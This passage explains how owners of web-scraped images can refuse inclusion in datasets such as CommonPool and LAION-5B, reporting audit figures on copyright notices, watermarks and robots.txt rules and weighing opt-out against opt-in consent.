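### Removal requests and links that stop working

Makers of web-scraped collections usually offer removal instead of asking for consent first. Hugging Face, which hosts CommonPool's table of links, works with a tool from the company Spawning that lets people search the collection and request removal. LAION-5B had a similar search page, but it was offline by the time of Hong and colleagues' 2025 audit, although people with the technical skill could still run the code.

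Because these collections are lists of links, their makers can remove items for future users. LAION-5B went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found that it linked to images of child sexual abuse. In August 2024, its makers released a version without the links to the detected images. A site owner can also prevent future downloads, without contacting the makers, by deleting an image or blocking access to it. About a fifth of the broken links in Hong and colleagues' sample of CommonPool failed because the site refused access. This helps only the person who controls the page, and copies made earlier remain.

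### How owners refuse, and whether anyone listens

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, looked for signs of refusal in two random samples of CommonPool, one of 12.8 million entries and one of 128 million. They kept only the entries with English captions and images that could still be downloaded, which left 4.8 million and 47.7 million.

They searched the captions, the words inside the pictures and the image files' metadata for copyright notices. They checked 955 pictures by eye for watermarks. For the 50 web domains that supplied the most pictures, they read the terms of service and the robots.txt files, which site owners can use to refuse particular crawlers by name.

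| Signal | Pictures examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice or claim | 47.7 million | 2.55% have one |
| Watermark | 955 | 11.1% have one |
| Terms of service | 2.1 million from the top 50 domains | 60% come from domains that prohibit scraping |
| robots.txt rule for GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler | 578,498 on sites that mention it | 93.1% are on sites that shut it out completely |

Scaled up, the first result suggests that about 122 million pictures have a copyright notice or claim. The estimated share with watermarks is between 9 and 13 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, which would mean more than a billion pictures if it holds across the collection. The different kinds of copyright notice rarely appeared together, so a curator who checked only captions would miss most of them. Software is little help with watermarks, since the best of four detectors found 59 per cent of them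 and about half of the pictures it flagged had none.

The 60 per cent figure applies only to the top 50 domains, which supply about 45 per cent of the pictures, so the finding covers roughly a quarter of the English sample. Many of these domains are storage services that hold pictures for other websites. CommonPool records the address of each picture but not of the page it appeared on, so it is hard to check the terms of the site that published it. Lee and colleagues recommend that future collections include both addresses.

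Anyone who runs the standard download script with its default settings will ignore most of these site-wide refusals. The script does not identify itself as an AI crawler, so a rule against GPTBot does not apply to it. Rules for all crawlers would apply, but of the pictures on sites with such rules, only 3.9 per cent were on sites that shut all crawlers out. In any case, a developer of the software told users that it ignores site-wide robots.txt files for practical reasons, though it does follow refusals attached to individual images. A careful user could add a check, and the audit did not track what each user did.

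CommonPool's makers took their links from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that respects robots.txt. But the links date from 2014 to 2022, and many sites began to block AI crawlers only in 2023. Lee and colleagues found that sites hosting about 314,000 of the sampled pictures now block Common Crawl completely. They suspect that the owners added the rule after the archive had copied their pages. CommonPool's table of links still sends new downloaders to those sites.

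Whether a site can enforce a robots.txt opt-out depends on the country. Hong and colleagues describe robots.txt as legally unenforceable, while Lee and colleagues report that it has legal force in Germany, with exceptions for scientific research.

### Why opting out is not the same as consenting

To opt out, people must first learn that they are included. The aunt at the wedding would have to hear of CommonPool, search its 12.8 billion entries for a picture she may never have seen, and then do the same for every other dataset. If she does nothing, the curators treat that as permission. Hong and colleagues do not regard this as meaningful consent, and Lee and colleagues want developers to use only material whose owners have opted in.

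None of the signals in the audit comes from the aunt in the photo, either. Photographers add watermarks and copyright notices, and site owners write terms and robots.txt files. Even if every downloader obeyed all of them, only the photographer and the site owner would have a say. An opt-in system for owners would also exclude the aunt unless it asked the people pictured.

Defenders of opt-out reply that nobody can ask permission for billions of items. Curators often don't know who is in a picture, and finding out would mean identifying strangers, which itself invades their privacy. Hong and colleagues accept much of this. Instead of relying on individual consent, they draw on legal scholars who would place duties on the collectors, such as gathering only what a stated purpose requires.

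The reply is right about billions of pictures, but opt-out is not a good substitute, because people face the same difficulty in finding and refusing billions of uses. The reply also assumes the collection must be that large. A developer who wants a model to recognise kettles or plants could use software to filter people out, as was done for PASS, and use pictures of a small set of paid volunteers for tests that need faces. The filter would miss some people, but far fewer would need protection. A developer of an image generator that must draw people can't filter them out, and would have to pay for pictures, train on fewer of them, or keep using pictures of people who never agreed.
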